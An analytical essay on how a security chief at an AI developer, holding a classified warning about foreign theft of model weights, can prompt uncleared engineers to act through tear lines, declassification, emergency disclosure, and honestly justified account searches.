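If the head of security tells an engineer, "Rotate this one account's key," he discloses the indicator. He has not explained what is wrong with the account, but out of perhaps thousands he has picked the one that the officer told him not to name, and the engineer will understand that there is a reason. The instruction would be defensible only if the engineer could see an independent explanation for the choice, such as an automatic report listing that key as the only one past its expiry date.

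He might try to hide the account in a group. If he asks for ten keys, an engineer guessing at random has a one in ten chance of choosing the right account, and with a thousand keys the chance is one in a thousand. Neither the order nor the agreement specifies how large a group is large enough. A group of ten also gives less protection if nine of the accounts belong to programs that could not reach the weights, since an engineer could rule those out.

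**"Look at this account since March"** is the most useful of the four and the most damaging disclosure. The engineer learns the account and the period, and could probably start finding traces of the intruders within an hour. If the date came from the agency, it may also reveal something about the source. Suppose the foreign service first mentioned the cluster in a message sent that March to only five people. If the date leaked back to that service, its investigators would know whose communications to examine. If the chief had chosen March because the company's logs begin then, the date would be harmless, but he would still have named the account.

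The fact that a warning exists can itself be secret. When it is, the cleared person can't safely say even "We have been warned," though this may seem the safest statement because he has named no account and ordered nothing.

The order lets an agency refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists when its existence is itself classified. The chief's job includes meeting intelligence officers, so if he says "warned", it will sound like "warned by the government". The officer did not expressly forbid the sentence, and the order does not settle whether it is allowed, so the chief should not say it until he has asked.

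### Whom to ask

The best time for the cleared person to ask what he may say is before he leaves the secure room. He can read his proposed sentences to the officer and ask which ones he may use. Exact wording helps because the officer can approve or reject "rotate every key tonight" on the spot, or find someone who can, while a question like "can I tell my team?" tends to get a vague answer.

The officer may not have the authority to let the cleared person share the information. An FBI agent may be delivering information from the NSA, and the agency that classified information can require others to get its consent before passing it on. Permission should therefore come from that agency, and in writing, because that is the form the agreement recognises. If the permission is itself classified, the agency can keep the document.

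Officials may also be unsure what is classified. Agencies record this, and the level, in classification guides. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes faults in eight of the nine guides that inspectors examined. Two did not give a level for each element of information. The guides came from the Commerce and State Departments and a military research agency, so they are weak evidence about the NSA's guides, but they suggest that a hesitant answer may reflect real uncertainty.

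If the chief thinks the agency has classified too much, he can formally challenge its decision, and the order forbids retaliation against him. A challenge will probably take longer than the intrusion, but it might help with the next warning.

### The chief executive, the lawyer and the outside investigators

The chief executive has no more right to the secret than the engineers do, so the security chief should ask the agency to brief the chief executive. Until it does, the security chief can explain what he wants to do and what it will cost, using only facts that did not come from his own briefing.

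The chief cannot share the warning with the general counsel, the company's senior lawyer, either. Section 4.1 has no exception for lawyers, and legal privilege does not authorise them to receive classified information. The chief can show the lawyer the blank SF-312, which is public, and ask what it requires. He cannot present the warning as a hypothetical with the same details. Involving a lawyer would be easier if he were charged with a crime, because defendants and their representatives may gain access to classified information under a special statute for criminal cases, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. If the company has a legal duty to report serious intrusions to investors or regulators, the general counsel may have to judge whether it applies without knowing the most important fact.

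Outside incident responders, whom companies hire to investigate break-ins, are more promising because some of them have worked for intelligence agencies and hold clearances. The chief may even know one from his previous career, but he would still have to verify officially that this person was authorised to hear the warning. A clearance held for another client's work does not show that. If the agency agrees, a cleared responder could become the second person who knows about the warning. If it does not, the chief can still hire the responder's firm to examine the whole cluster, and its investigators can discuss anything they find there with the engineers.

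### Withholding a reason and inventing one

Sooner or later the chief executive will ask the cleared person, "Has the government told you something?" If the answer is yes but secret, the cleared person cannot say so, and "no" would be a lie. "I can't discuss that" is honest, but it will sound very much like yes on the day the cleared person asks for an emergency budget.

If the cleared person refuses to discuss contacts with intelligence agencies only after receiving a warning, the refusal can reveal that there is one. He can reduce this risk by also refusing in months without a warning. If he has always answered such questions freely, it is too late to start, and he might consider a cover story, for example that the company's auditors want every key replaced by Friday.

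The agreement requires him to keep the information from unauthorised people. He can do that by saying nothing, so it does not require him to lie. Whether he may lie to his own staff is mainly an ethical question, although a false reason in a budget request could also breach his duties to the company.

There is a serious case for the lie. If the cleared person gives no reason, the engineers are likely to guess at one, and one of the 40 may repeat a correct guess to a friend or may be working for the intruders. Revealing too much could also endanger an informant. The engineers lose little by comparison, since they would replace the same keys on the same night whatever the reason. Many of them might approve of the deception if they later learned what it had protected. People already tolerate something similar when an employer runs a fire drill without saying it is a drill.

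Engineers who are given a false reason for an order would work somewhat differently from those who are given none. The lie gives them a wrong idea of what matters when the chief depends on their judgment. An engineer who believes that the auditors want new keys will replace them and fill in the form. If he comes across a strange login at two in the morning, he may leave it for next week, because auditors do not care about it. An engineer who is given no explanation is more likely to wonder what the order is for and report the login.

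The cover story is also easy to expose. The engineer may ask the auditors which keys they consider most urgent, and the chief must then recruit someone in finance to support the story or admit he made it up. Once the engineers know he lied, they will ask what was important enough to lie about, and may come closer to the secret than if he had refused to explain. They will also doubt him the next time he passes on a real request from the auditors.

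The fire drill comparison fails for a related reason. Staff know that their employer runs unannounced drills and have accepted the practice, but they have not agreed that the head of security may invent reasons for his orders. A developer could ask its staff to agree to this in advance, but they would then distrust every reason he gave.

On balance, the chief should withhold the reason rather than invent one. Inventing one would be justified only if silence would probably expose a human source and the agency had no other way to protect that person. Even then, he should not lie to the chief executive about the size of the risk, because the chief executive would be deciding for the whole company based on false information. He can give a true but incomplete reason if it would justify the order on its own. For example, if the keys really are two years old and company policy is to replace them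 annually, he can say so without deceiving anyone about why the work is worth doing.

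## How a secret warning is turned into something uncleared staff can use

The security chief cannot relax the restrictions on his warning, but the agency that imposed them can. It could rewrite the warning without the secrets, declassify the account name, brief a few engineers, or have a cleared outside firm use the name on the company's behalf, though he has no legal right to any of these.

Agencies are cautious because using what only they know about attackers to defend an ordinary network may expose the source of that knowledge, and they may then lose the source. Ziring and Thomas, two technical directors at the NSA, describe this problem in *Using Classified Intelligence to Defend Unclassified Networks*, which offers a partial taxonomy of the situations in which it arises and weighs three general approaches to solving it. An agency that learns the internet address of a hostile server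 can include it in a public list of a hundred addresses. The service account in the running example would be harder to disguise because it exists at only one company, so anyone who notices the agency's interest in it knows which operation the agency has uncovered.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) instructed the NSA and several departments to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. These partnerships may include threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, and technical support like that given to defence contractors. But the memorandum did not change the classification rules, so an officer who wants to help a developer still needs a lawful way to pass on each fact.

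### Tear lines

A tear line is a part of an intelligence report that the agency writes for a wider audience than the rest. A September 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (ICD 209), sets the rules. The text must give the substance of the report and stay consistent with its facts and judgments, but leave out anything that identifies sources, methods or operations. A tear line can still be classified, and a Secret extract from a Top Secret report would be no use to the 40 engineers.

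In the running example, the agency's original paragraph might read like this:

> (TOP SECRET) On 4 March an officer of Country A's intelligence service wrote to five colleagues that his team still had access to the company's training cluster through the service account ckpt-sync-07. The intelligence service probably intends to copy the weights of an unreleased model.

The engineers might receive this:

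> (UNCLASSIFIED) A foreign actor probably has access to a computing cluster at your company and may intend to copy model weights. The actor may be using valid credentials.

An engineer can act on the second version. "Valid credentials" suggests examining logins before hunting for malicious software, and the mention of weights shows which files matter. But the account name, the date and the country are gone. With the date, he would have known how far back to search, and the country's usual methods might have given him a hint.

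Suppose the cluster has 3,000 service accounts and an engineer needs half an hour to examine each one. With the original paragraph, one engineer could check the right account in half an hour. With only the tear line, five engineers working eight-hour days would need more than seven weeks to check them all. Scripts would shorten the work, but they might miss intruders who imitate a program's normal behaviour, as might a tired engineer with no particular reason to suspect the account.

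If the agency also allowed the words "a service account that can read model weights", and only 200 accounts can, the same five engineers would finish in two and a half days. Under ICD 209, whoever requests a tear line may propose wording, and the agency that produced the report must look for ways to accommodate it, although the agency has the final say. The security chief can make agreement easier by telling the officer how many accounts each description would cover, which the agency probably doesn't know.

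He cannot make the request himself, because the procedure is for one intelligence agency to ask another. If the FBI briefed him on an NSA report, the FBI would have to ask the NSA. The NSA would generally have seven days to answer a routine request and 24 hours to answer an urgent one. An urgent request must concern an imminent or immediate threat to US persons or to the country, including its critical infrastructure. American intelligence rules usually count a US corporation as a "US person", so a theft in progress arguably qualifies even if AI developers are not critical infrastructure. Seven days is most of the nine that intruders need to copy a terabyte slowly. At the faster speed described earlier, they would finish in 22 hours, before even an urgent answer was due.

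The agency may also refuse the request. It must then explain why, and the requester can appeal to the agency's head. If agency heads cannot settle a dispute, they can take it to the Director of National Intelligence.

Under ICD 209, intelligence reports about threats should generally come with tear lines. If a report is still unevaluated and identifies a specific American target, the agency must attach an unclassified tear line that indicates how credible the source is. But agencies may leave out counterintelligence information, intelligence from the most restricted compartments, and material that a foreign government supplied on conditions. A report that a foreign spy service is stealing from an American company is counterintelligence almost by definition, and if it rests on an intercepted message, it may well be in a restricted compartment. The company could therefore receive an accurate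 tear line that contains almost no useful information.

The country responsible is not always secret. The NSA, CISA and the FBI publicly blamed Chinese companies for distilling American models, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026). But the country is one of the less useful details for an engineer looking for one account among thousands.

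### Declassifying the account name

Downgrading information means moving it to a lower classification level. This would not help the engineers, because people without clearances are not allowed to see Confidential information either. They need the agency to declassify the connection between the account and the intruders.

Under Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (White House, 2009), the official who originally classified the information can declassify it, as can that official's successor or a supervisor with the same authority. An agency can also delegate this power to others in writing. The Director of National Intelligence can order the declassification of information about intelligence sources and methods after consulting the head of the agency concerned. The officer in the secure room is probably none of these people. The order sets no deadline for a request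 like the security chief's, so declassification could take far longer than a tear line.

Companies have complained for years about how the government declassifies information. "Each part of the government has its own declassification processes," Thomas Gann of the security company McAfee told FCW for its November 2017 article *How to fix information sharing, according to industry*. If a warning combines an NSA intercept with a report from an FBI informant, both agencies may have to agree to declassify it, each following its own procedure. Gann thought agencies should classify less and keep secret only what took intelligence capabilities to obtain.

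Patricia Cagliostro of the security company Anomali went further, telling a congressional hearing that an indicator's association with a particular attacker, or the way the government discovered it, might be sensitive, but that the indicator itself should not be. Her argument is persuasive for a malicious file that has turned up at 50 companies, since any of them might have reported it. It works less well for the account in the running example, because the account's name means nothing until someone connects it with an intruder, and very few people outside the foreign service could have made that connection.

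In *Preparing for the Future*, Knake (2019), a former White House cybersecurity official, agreed that declassification was slow and cumbersome, but said this was largely because there is usually a good reason to keep the information from the public. The National Intelligence University (2024), which trains intelligence officers, argues that declassified threat assessments can help businesses understand the risks they face. Such an assessment could help a board decide on a security budget. But agencies can write one about the AI industry in general without mentioning any account, and that would not help the engineers find this account.

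An agency can also declassify a warning without publishing it. Agencies often share unclassified warnings under the Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels tell recipients how far they may pass information on. One label limits it to the recipient's own organisation. The blog Chemical Facility Security News proposed a firmer restriction in 2013, a protected but unclassified category modelled on the rules for security information about chemical plants. Either approach would let all 40 engineers discuss the account by email and search for it on their ordinary computers. But the agency would have to trust all 40 of them and everyone else with access to their email, and the intruders might be able to read that email too.

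The agency could also decide in advance when the secrecy ends. The order lets the official who classifies information choose a date or event for declassification, and that event could be when the company has replaced every key on the cluster. The engineers would learn the name too late to use it in the search, but could still find out how the intruders had got in and why nobody had noticed.

Warnings from allies occasionally have lighter restrictions. If a foreign government protects its information less strictly than the United States protects Confidential material, an American agency may apply similarly light rules, which can allow an uncleared person with a need-to-know to see the information. A low-level British notice might qualify, but a Top Secret GCHQ intercept would not.

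### Telling a few engineers

The agency could read in one or two engineers instead of changing the warning. They would get access only to this information, perhaps for a single briefing. Each would still have to meet the order's three conditions, including being found eligible.

The delay depends mainly on how much checking the agency demands. An engineer who recently left government with a clearance might be ready in a day or two, but the checks on someone no government has investigated could take longer than the theft itself. The June 2026 memorandum lets agencies help companies vet their staff, so a developer could ask for that help now with a few suitable engineers. This would not give the engineers clearances, but it might leave fewer checks to do in an emergency.

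This method preserves the most detail. The agency can give the engineer the account name, the date and anything else he needs, and leave out the source. The best candidate is probably someone who administers the cluster's logs, even if more senior people are available, because he can retrieve the account's records without sending a colleague a revealing request. After seeing them, he can also tell the agency whether its information makes sense, which the security chief probably could not do from memory in a room without a computer.

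The engineer leaves the room under the same lifelong duty of silence as the security chief. He may not want that duty, and the company should let him decline it. He also needs precise instructions about using his own tools. The account name is not secret in the company's records, but a log of his searches would show his sudden interest in one account, and intruders who can read that log might notice. He should therefore ask the officer whether he may type the name into the company's search system, and whether he must search for other accounts at the same time to hide which one matters.

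Two people can investigate quietly, but they may not be able to repair a cluster that 40 people run. If the intruders have copied other passwords or left hidden programs behind, the rest of the team will have to help. Before he starts, the engineer should ask which findings he may share with them. Otherwise he may find clear evidence of the theft in the company's own logs and be afraid to mention it.

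### Emergency disclosure

Section 4.2(b) of Executive Order 13526 lets an agency head or a designated official authorise emergency disclosure to people who are not eligible for access to classified information, if it is necessary to respond to "an imminent threat to life or in defense of the homeland". This includes information that normally requires the originating agency's consent. An FBI official with this authority could therefore tell the engineers something from an NSA report and inform the NSA afterwards.

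The regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Emergency authority* requires an official who discloses classified information in an emergency to share the absolute minimum with as few people as possible, tell them which parts are classified, and obtain a signed nondisclosure agreement. A government body must keep any documents except in the most extraordinary circumstances. The official must notify the originating agency within 72 hours or as soon as the emergency permits, and in any case within 30 days. The information remains classified, so engineers who hear it cannot repeat it to their colleagues.

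This is potentially the fastest method, since one authorised official can decide on the spot. It is much less certain whether the theft of model weights meets the threshold.

A lawyer could argue that the theft of a model's weights meets the order's test, because the order lists "in defense of the homeland" as an alternative to a threat to life and does not define it. Some models are now plainly relevant to national defence. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos as able to find weaknesses across computer networks quickly. A foreign intelligence service that stole such a model could use it against American hospitals or power stations without the developer's safeguards. The harm would come later, but the last chance to prevent it would be while the weights were being copied, because nobody can recall stolen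 weights.

One argument against using the emergency exception is that President George W. Bush introduced nearly the same phrase in March 2003, 18 months after the attacks of 11 September, when its obvious use was telling a police officer or a hospital about an impending attack. Foreign services have also stolen valuable American technology for decades, including military aircraft designs. If every such theft justified emergency disclosure, the exception would override much of the rule. The disclosure must also be necessary. If the engineers can shut the intruders out by replacing every key, an official may reasonably conclude that they don't need to know why.

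The stronger case depends on the model. "Defense of the homeland" fairly describes the engineers' work if the government has good evidence that the model could help attack critical infrastructure, that intruders are copying it now, and that the engineers cannot stop them without the account name. The phrase is hard to justify for an unreleased model that is only somewhat better than its public competitors. The "probably" in the security chief's warning would make any official more hesitant. A developer can give the government test results for its most dangerous models in advance, so that nobody has to start this argument during an emergency.

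### Canada's wider power to disclose

Canada has a broader rule that does not require an emergency. The Countering Foreign Interference Act, which became law in June 2024, lets the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) disclose information to any person or entity to build resilience against threats to Canada's security. Before that, CSIS could disclose information only within government, with limited exceptions.

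Before CSIS discloses the information to a company, it must have given it to a federal department or agency whose work it concerns. The disclosure may not contain personal information about a Canadian citizen, a permanent resident or anyone in Canada, except the recipient, and it may not name any Canadian company except the one receiving it. If the intruders had broken into a Canadian developer such as Cohere, it seems CSIS could disclose the account name to that developer, because the name belongs to a program rather than a person and the only company involved would be the recipient.

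The Act removes a legal barrier, but it does not oblige CSIS to disclose anything, and CSIS would still have to protect its sources. If the original information came from the NSA, Canada would normally also need American consent. US agencies already have the power to talk to companies, but the difficulty is finding someone at the company who is allowed to hear the warning. A similar US law would therefore help less in the running example than it might appear to.

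### Letting a cleared firm use the secret

An agency can also give its indicators to a cleared company that protects other companies' networks, so those companies benefit without learning the secret. The Department of Homeland Security did this through Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS), a voluntary programme that grew out of an earlier pilot for defence contractors.

Suppose an intelligence agency learned the domain name of a server that intruders used. It would give the name to Homeland Security, which would pass it to an accredited internet or telecommunications provider. Providers had to complete a rigorous accreditation of their systems before receiving such information, according to CISA's *Detection and Prevention*. The provider would then compare the name with its customers' traffic and block or report any match. The government did not monitor the customers' networks, according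 to CISA's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services* (2021). Any US-based organisation could enrol, so an AI company would not have needed a clearance or a government contract.

| Service | What the provider does | What it might catch in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name sinkholing | Blocks access to listed malicious domain names | A connection to the intruders' server, if they use a listed name |
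| Email filtering | Blocks messages that match listed criteria | A deceptive email sent to steal a password, but nothing after the intruders are inside |
| Netflow analysis | Examines records of connections and sends the customer alerts | A transfer to a listed address, if the provider can see the connection |

None of the three services could use the account name, because it appears in the cluster's own login records, while the provider sees lookups, emails and connections at the edge of the network. For the services to help, the agency would need to know something else, such as the address the intruders were sending the weights to.

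Even then, the provider might not see the transfer. Many developers train models on clusters rented from cloud companies, and data can leave such a cluster through the cloud company's connections without passing through the developer's office network or its ECS provider. The intruders could also copy the weights to storage they had rented in the same cloud, so the files would not cross the public internet. If the traffic did pass through the provider, encryption would hide its contents. Connection records would still show that a terabyte had left, but the provider would raise an alert only if it recognised the destination or had instructions to look for large transfers. ECS would therefore be a poor way to detect this theft, though a useful extra safeguard for staff email and office computers.

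A cloud company could do better, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google run classified clouds for the US government and employ cleared engineers. With the developer's consent, one of these engineers might search the cloud company's records of which accounts had read which files. The agency and the cloud company would have to agree beforehand on what an alert could contain, since "unusual activity on ckpt-sync-07" would reveal what the agency wanted to hide. An alert that identified only a group of machines might be acceptable, and the developer's engineers could then look for the account. A developer that owned its data centre could not use this arrangement.

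ECS customers had trouble judging whether the service was worth having because they could not find out what the provider had blocked or why. *Sharing Classified Cyber Threat Information With the Private Sector* (Knake, Council on Foreign Relations, 2018) attributes slow adoption partly to this "black box" design. Blocking a connection stops one attempt, but without some explanation the customer cannot tell whether the same attacker is still somewhere else in its network. CISA's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)* is now in the agency's archive of potentially outdated material, so it is unclear whether a developer could still enrol.

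### Knake's classified network

In 2018, Knake proposed that Homeland Security build a network to give classified information directly to companies whose failure could cause a regional or national catastrophe. The Pentagon already had such a network for defence contractors. Intelligence agencies would learn what the companies needed and deliberately collect information about threats to them, rather than passing on whatever turned up. Members of the companies' threat intelligence teams would receive clearances first. Chief executives and directors would not need to hold clearances or even be American citizens.

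He saw several obstacles. About five million Americans already had clearances, and adding more people would increase the risk of leaks. Many infrastructure companies had foreign owners, and many American chief executives refused to submit to background checks. Agencies would also have to decide which companies to spy for and what other work to drop. The United States had long objected to governments spying to help their own companies compete, so it would have to distinguish that practice from spying to protect companies from attack. The distinction would be especially delicate for AI developers. If the NSA studied a Chinese competitor to see whether it had stolen an American model, it might also learn things that the American company would want to know.

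In 2019 Knake was still asking Congress for the network. He suggested a small pilot at the Secret level for banks, using secure phones, laptops and encryption cards. He thought tear lines and personal briefings could never provide enough detail in time, and that briefings were good for raising awareness but not for day-to-day defence. He also explained that an earlier Homeland Security warning network had failed because it carried only unclassified information, which companies could get more easily over the ordinary internet. The department cancelled it in 2013, when no information was flowing over it.

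He got part of what he wanted. He had complained that rules for clearing companies outside the defence industry had languished since 2015, and the industrial security rule of 2020 provides for Homeland Security's programme for critical infrastructure. There is no public sign that the department built the network itself. In *Challenges and Opportunities of Enabling Information Sharing* (January 2024), the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, a professional association that had backed the version for banks, was still examining the obstacles. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a separate AI Threat Fusion Center.

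A classified terminal at the company would help the security chief with some practical problems. He could receive a list of 50 addresses without memorising it. He could also learn at midnight that the intruders had switched accounts, and ask the agency a follow-up question after looking at the logs. But the company would need a secure room for the terminal, and the 40 engineers outside it would still not be allowed to see the screen.

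## Ordering repairs without giving the reason

If the agency loosens none of its restrictions, the security chief knows the name of the intruders' account but cannot use it or tell it to the 40 engineers. He can still order staff to search logs, replace keys and rebuild machines, as heads of security routinely do. His best course is to order work that would make sense without any warning, and to make it broad enough to include the intruders' account. If the engineers then find traces of the intruders in the company's own records, they can treat the case as an ordinary break-in without knowing why he ordered the search.

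### Which measures need a reason

An engineer told to keep log files longer can do it just as well without knowing why. Searching for hidden access requires him to decide, many times a day, what seems odd and whether to pursue it, and he will decide better if he knows what he is looking for. Halting a training run takes little skill, but whoever approves it will ask what justifies the expense.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, divides the work similarly. Engineers and administrators help investigate incidents and repair systems, while the company's leaders may keep the decision to shut down or rebuild critical services.

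| Measure | Who decides or does the work | What they need to know | What the intruders may notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs for longer | Security chief | Only the order | Very little |
| Limit outgoing traffic from machines that hold weights | Security chief | Which transfers are legitimate | Their copying slows down |
| Replace all keys | Security chief, with engineers choosing the hour | Which programs will stop | Their stolen key fails |
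| Search the cluster for hidden access | Engineers | What kind of access matters, and how far back to look | The search, if they can read security records |
| Rebuild machines from clean software | Engineers | Which machines to trust, and in what order to replace them | They lose each rebuilt machine |
| Halt a training run | Chief executive | The danger, the cost and the length of the halt | The halt itself |
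| Delay a release | Chief executive, perhaps the board | The same, plus what to tell customers | Possibly a public announcement |

### The first hours

The chief should preserve the logs first, because nobody can recover a deleted record. If the company deletes login records after 30 days and the intruders arrived in the spring, it loses another day of evidence every night. Keeping the records requires only storage, and the chief can order it without much discussion. He should also have them copied to a system that the cluster's service accounts cannot alter, since the intruders control at least one of those accounts.

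Next he can slow any copying. If he limits the machines that hold weights to a total of one megabit per second, except for transfers to approved destinations, copying out a terabyte would take about three months. RAND has publicly recommended that developers start work on physical limits of this kind, so he can cite that as his reason. A limit set in software is weaker than a physical one, because an intruder with administrator access can remove it. The limit also fails if the intruders send the files to an approved destination, such as the company's own cloud storage. It may also come too late. Intruders who began copying at ten megabits per second a week before the briefing would already have three-quarters of the terabyte, although a model with a quarter of its weights missing probably will not run properly.

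Replacing every key may be premature as a third order, although it was the least revealing of the instructions he considered earlier. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intruders had entered American government networks through a tampered update to SolarWinds, a widely used network management program. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* told the worst-affected agencies to investigate first, then cut the network off from the internet, remove the malicious software and rebuild machines, and only then replace most of their passwords and keys. This sequence matters because a program hidden on a machine can read a new key as soon as it arrives.

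If one stolen key is the intruders' only way in, replacing all the keys tonight ends the theft. If they have another way in, replacing the keys alerts them that someone is looking for them but doesn't remove them. The chief does not know which is true. He might reasonably wait a few days while the traffic limit holds, and replace the keys at once if a large transfer starts. But NIST warns that an intruder left in place may gain more access or break into other systems.

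### A search that would make sense anyway

Before giving an order, the chief can ask himself whether he could defend it, with the same scope and deadline, to an auditor who had never heard of the secure room. The order "Examine every account that can read model weights" easily passes this test. RAND's urgent recommendations to developers include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. A developer can hardly do either without finding out who and what has access now.

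The chief can also cite public advice for a search that doesn't start from an indicator. CISA's own hackers once imitated skilled attackers at a federal agency, and CISA then showed the defenders how some of the techniques had evaded searches for known indicators. After the exercise, CISA (2024) advised organisations to rely mainly on monitoring behaviour, by recording what is normal and investigating departures from it. This suits the chief because he cannot give his engineers the indicator.

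Suppose, as before, that 200 of the cluster's 3,000 service accounts can read weights. The engineers first write down each of these accounts' jobs. The account named in the invented warning, ckpt-sync-07, is meant to copy checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training) from the training machines to storage every hour. A script then lists every time one of the 200 accounts logged in from an unfamiliar machine, read files outside its job or sent data to a new address.

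The list might have 90 entries. Within a day or two, the teams that own the accounts attribute 80 of them to new hardware, renamed folders and a researcher's forgotten test. Nobody can explain one of the remaining ten, which shows ckpt-sync-07 reading the files of the finished, unreleased model at 3 a.m. from a machine used for software testing.

The engineers now have evidence from the company's own records, found by a method they can describe to anyone. They can share it as long as the chief adds nothing from his briefing. NIST recommends declaring an incident when suspicious activity meets criteria the company has already defined, so the decision need not depend on the chief's opinion. The team can then follow an ordinary procedure, perhaps one borrowed from CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024).

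One account can lead the engineers to the rest of the intrusion. CISA's SolarWinds guidance treats every credential found on a compromised machine as at risk, and every system later accessed with those credentials as compromised. The engineers therefore list the keys stored on the testing machine, check where each has been used since, and repeat the process at every new machine. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) describes a web application that helps defenders build a removal plan from the techniques they have found. The engineers can then finish the job without the chief telling them which country is responsible.

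The method depends on how far back the logs go. If the intruders came in March and the logs start later, the testing machine will look like one that ckpt-sync-07 has always used. The engineers should therefore compare each account's activity with its written purpose as well as its history.

The chief can also give away what he knows by steering the search. Suppose the engineers agree to review the 50 most suspicious accounts, and ckpt-sync-07 ranks 63rd. If he asks them to continue to number 65, a sharp engineer will look closely at the last 15. He could extend the review to all 200 if he has a reason that applies to all of them, but it's safer to set the scope before anyone has seen a result. He should let someone else chair the meetings and avoid searching for the account himself, because the search system will record his query.

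### When the search needs the agency's consent

Even a search of all 200 accounts can reveal that a warning exists. If the company has never reviewed its service accounts and starts the morning after its head of security visits an FBI office, his staff may guess that he received a warning there.

The intruders may draw a more dangerous conclusion. In the invented warning, a foreign officer wrote about ckpt-sync-07 to five colleagues on 4 March. If the company started examining every account with access to weights two days later, and the intruders noticed, their service might ask who had read that message. The chief cannot see this danger, because the agency has not told him how or when it learned about the account.

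So before he starts, he should tell the officer which accounts the search will cover, when it will begin, what reason he will give, and what the engineers will do if they find something. He needs the agency's consent if the existence of the intrusion is classified and the search would point to it, or if the warning has made him search sooner or more narrowly than his public reason supports. A search scheduled before the briefing, with its scope unchanged, is much less likely to reveal anything, though he must still obey any instruction to leave the intruders alone.

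Consent to the search may not cover removing what the engineers find. They are free to discuss their findings, but if they shut the account an hour later, the foreign intelligence service may wonder how they found it so quickly. It's better to settle with the officer in advance when the account can be shut than to invent a delay once the engineers are ready to act.

### True reasons for the work

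Public events sometimes give the chief a true reason that would justify the order on its own.

On Saturday 5 December 2026, the FBI warned that hackers were using AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to automate attacks from the first scan of a target to the theft of its data. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the notice listed 102 internet addresses linked to the attacks and urged companies to replace permanent machine credentials, which often include the keys to service accounts. On Monday, a security chief acting on a classified warning could forward the notice to his engineers and order new keys for every service account without lying. The order would not seem strange at an AI developer, because the FBI named technology and semiconductor companies among the targets of ARTEX, one of the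 hacking tools, as Skinner (2026) quotes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

The alert is less useful for the search. The FBI dated the use of ARTEX to August and the wider campaigns to October, so the alert gives the engineers no reason to read logs from March. It also described attackers who cause sudden bursts of traffic and create several accounts within seconds. An engineer looking for those signs could easily miss a spy who logs in once a night with a valid key. The 102 addresses need care too, because cloud companies reassign addresses, and the FBI told organisations to check the listed ones before blocking any.

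A break-in at another company can justify different work. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agents got in through flaws in business software and reached meeting transcripts, salary details and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Anthropic replied that the access was limited and that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

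Any other developer could have spent the following week reviewing the outside software connected to its own systems, and could have cited Anthropic's response. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 recounts reporting by *The Washington Post*. But Cathedral did not reach Anthropic's model weights, so the case better justifies reviewing business software than searching a training cluster. A chief who wants to extend the review to the cluster can ask whether any of that software holds keys to it, which is a sensible question anyway.

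An audit finding can serve as the stated reason for a repair only if an auditor has already made it. Most security chiefs have a list of old findings that nobody has had time to fix, and moving one to the top is honest. Asking an auditor for a new finding to justify the repair is close to inventing a reason, and suggesting where to look could disclose the account.

A scheduled exercise is also a good reason to give, if one is really scheduled. RAND recommends that developers hire outsiders to imitate the attackers they fear, and engineers expect to search for hidden access during such a test. But an engineer who finds real intruders may assume they are the hired ones, so the company needs someone who can say within minutes whether a suspicious login belongs to the exercise.

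The hardest question to answer honestly is why an order is being given now. A developer may be able to cite an FBI alert to explain an urgent order for a week or two, but later the alert will explain only a routine one. Rather than wait for convenient news, the developer could adopt a policy in advance. Several times a year, on dates drawn at random, the security team would search all the accounts that can read model weights, and the head of security could order two more searches a year without giving a reason. Staff would know the rule and accept it, as they accept fire drills, and nobody would have to deceive them. The head of security would need to use both extra searches even in years without a warning, or engineers would soon learn that an extra search meant one had arrived.

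### Keeping the work secret from the intruders

There is another good reason for saying little, and it has nothing to do with classification. The intruders may be reading the company's messages.

CISA's *Eviction Guidance* (2021) told the agencies worst affected by the SolarWinds intrusion not to discuss their repair plans on any compromised system, whether with colleagues or outsiders. A later intrusion at Microsoft illustrates the danger. In January 2024, the company disclosed that a Russian intelligence group had entered the email accounts of senior executives and of security and legal staff, initially to find out what Microsoft knew about the group. The intrusion began in late November, and Microsoft did not detect it until 12 January. If intruders like these had read a message about ckpt-sync-07, they could have moved to another account before an engineer opened the logs.

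The notes to ArmorText's podcast, *The Lock & Key Lounge*, warn that intruders search email and Slack and even join the calls on which defenders plan their response. ArmorText has an interest in giving this warning because it sells separate communication systems, but the Microsoft case and Cathedral's intrusion both support the general point. According to 凤凰网, the Slack messages reached in Cathedral's intrusion included discussions of advanced AI models.

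Talking in person is safer, but not completely safe. Tangermann reports that in October 2026 the authorities arrested a man accused of bugging an executive conference room at OpenAI. He has pleaded not guilty. Whatever the court decides, a company with thousands of employees cannot assume they are all loyal, and the chief cannot rule out that one of his 40 engineers gave the intruders their key.

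He can therefore truthfully tell the engineers that the company never uses its normal systems to discuss the reasons for security work, because an intruder or a disloyal colleague might learn them. NIST likewise recommends that only authorised staff see incident records, so a company that told each person only what the task required would be following standard practice.

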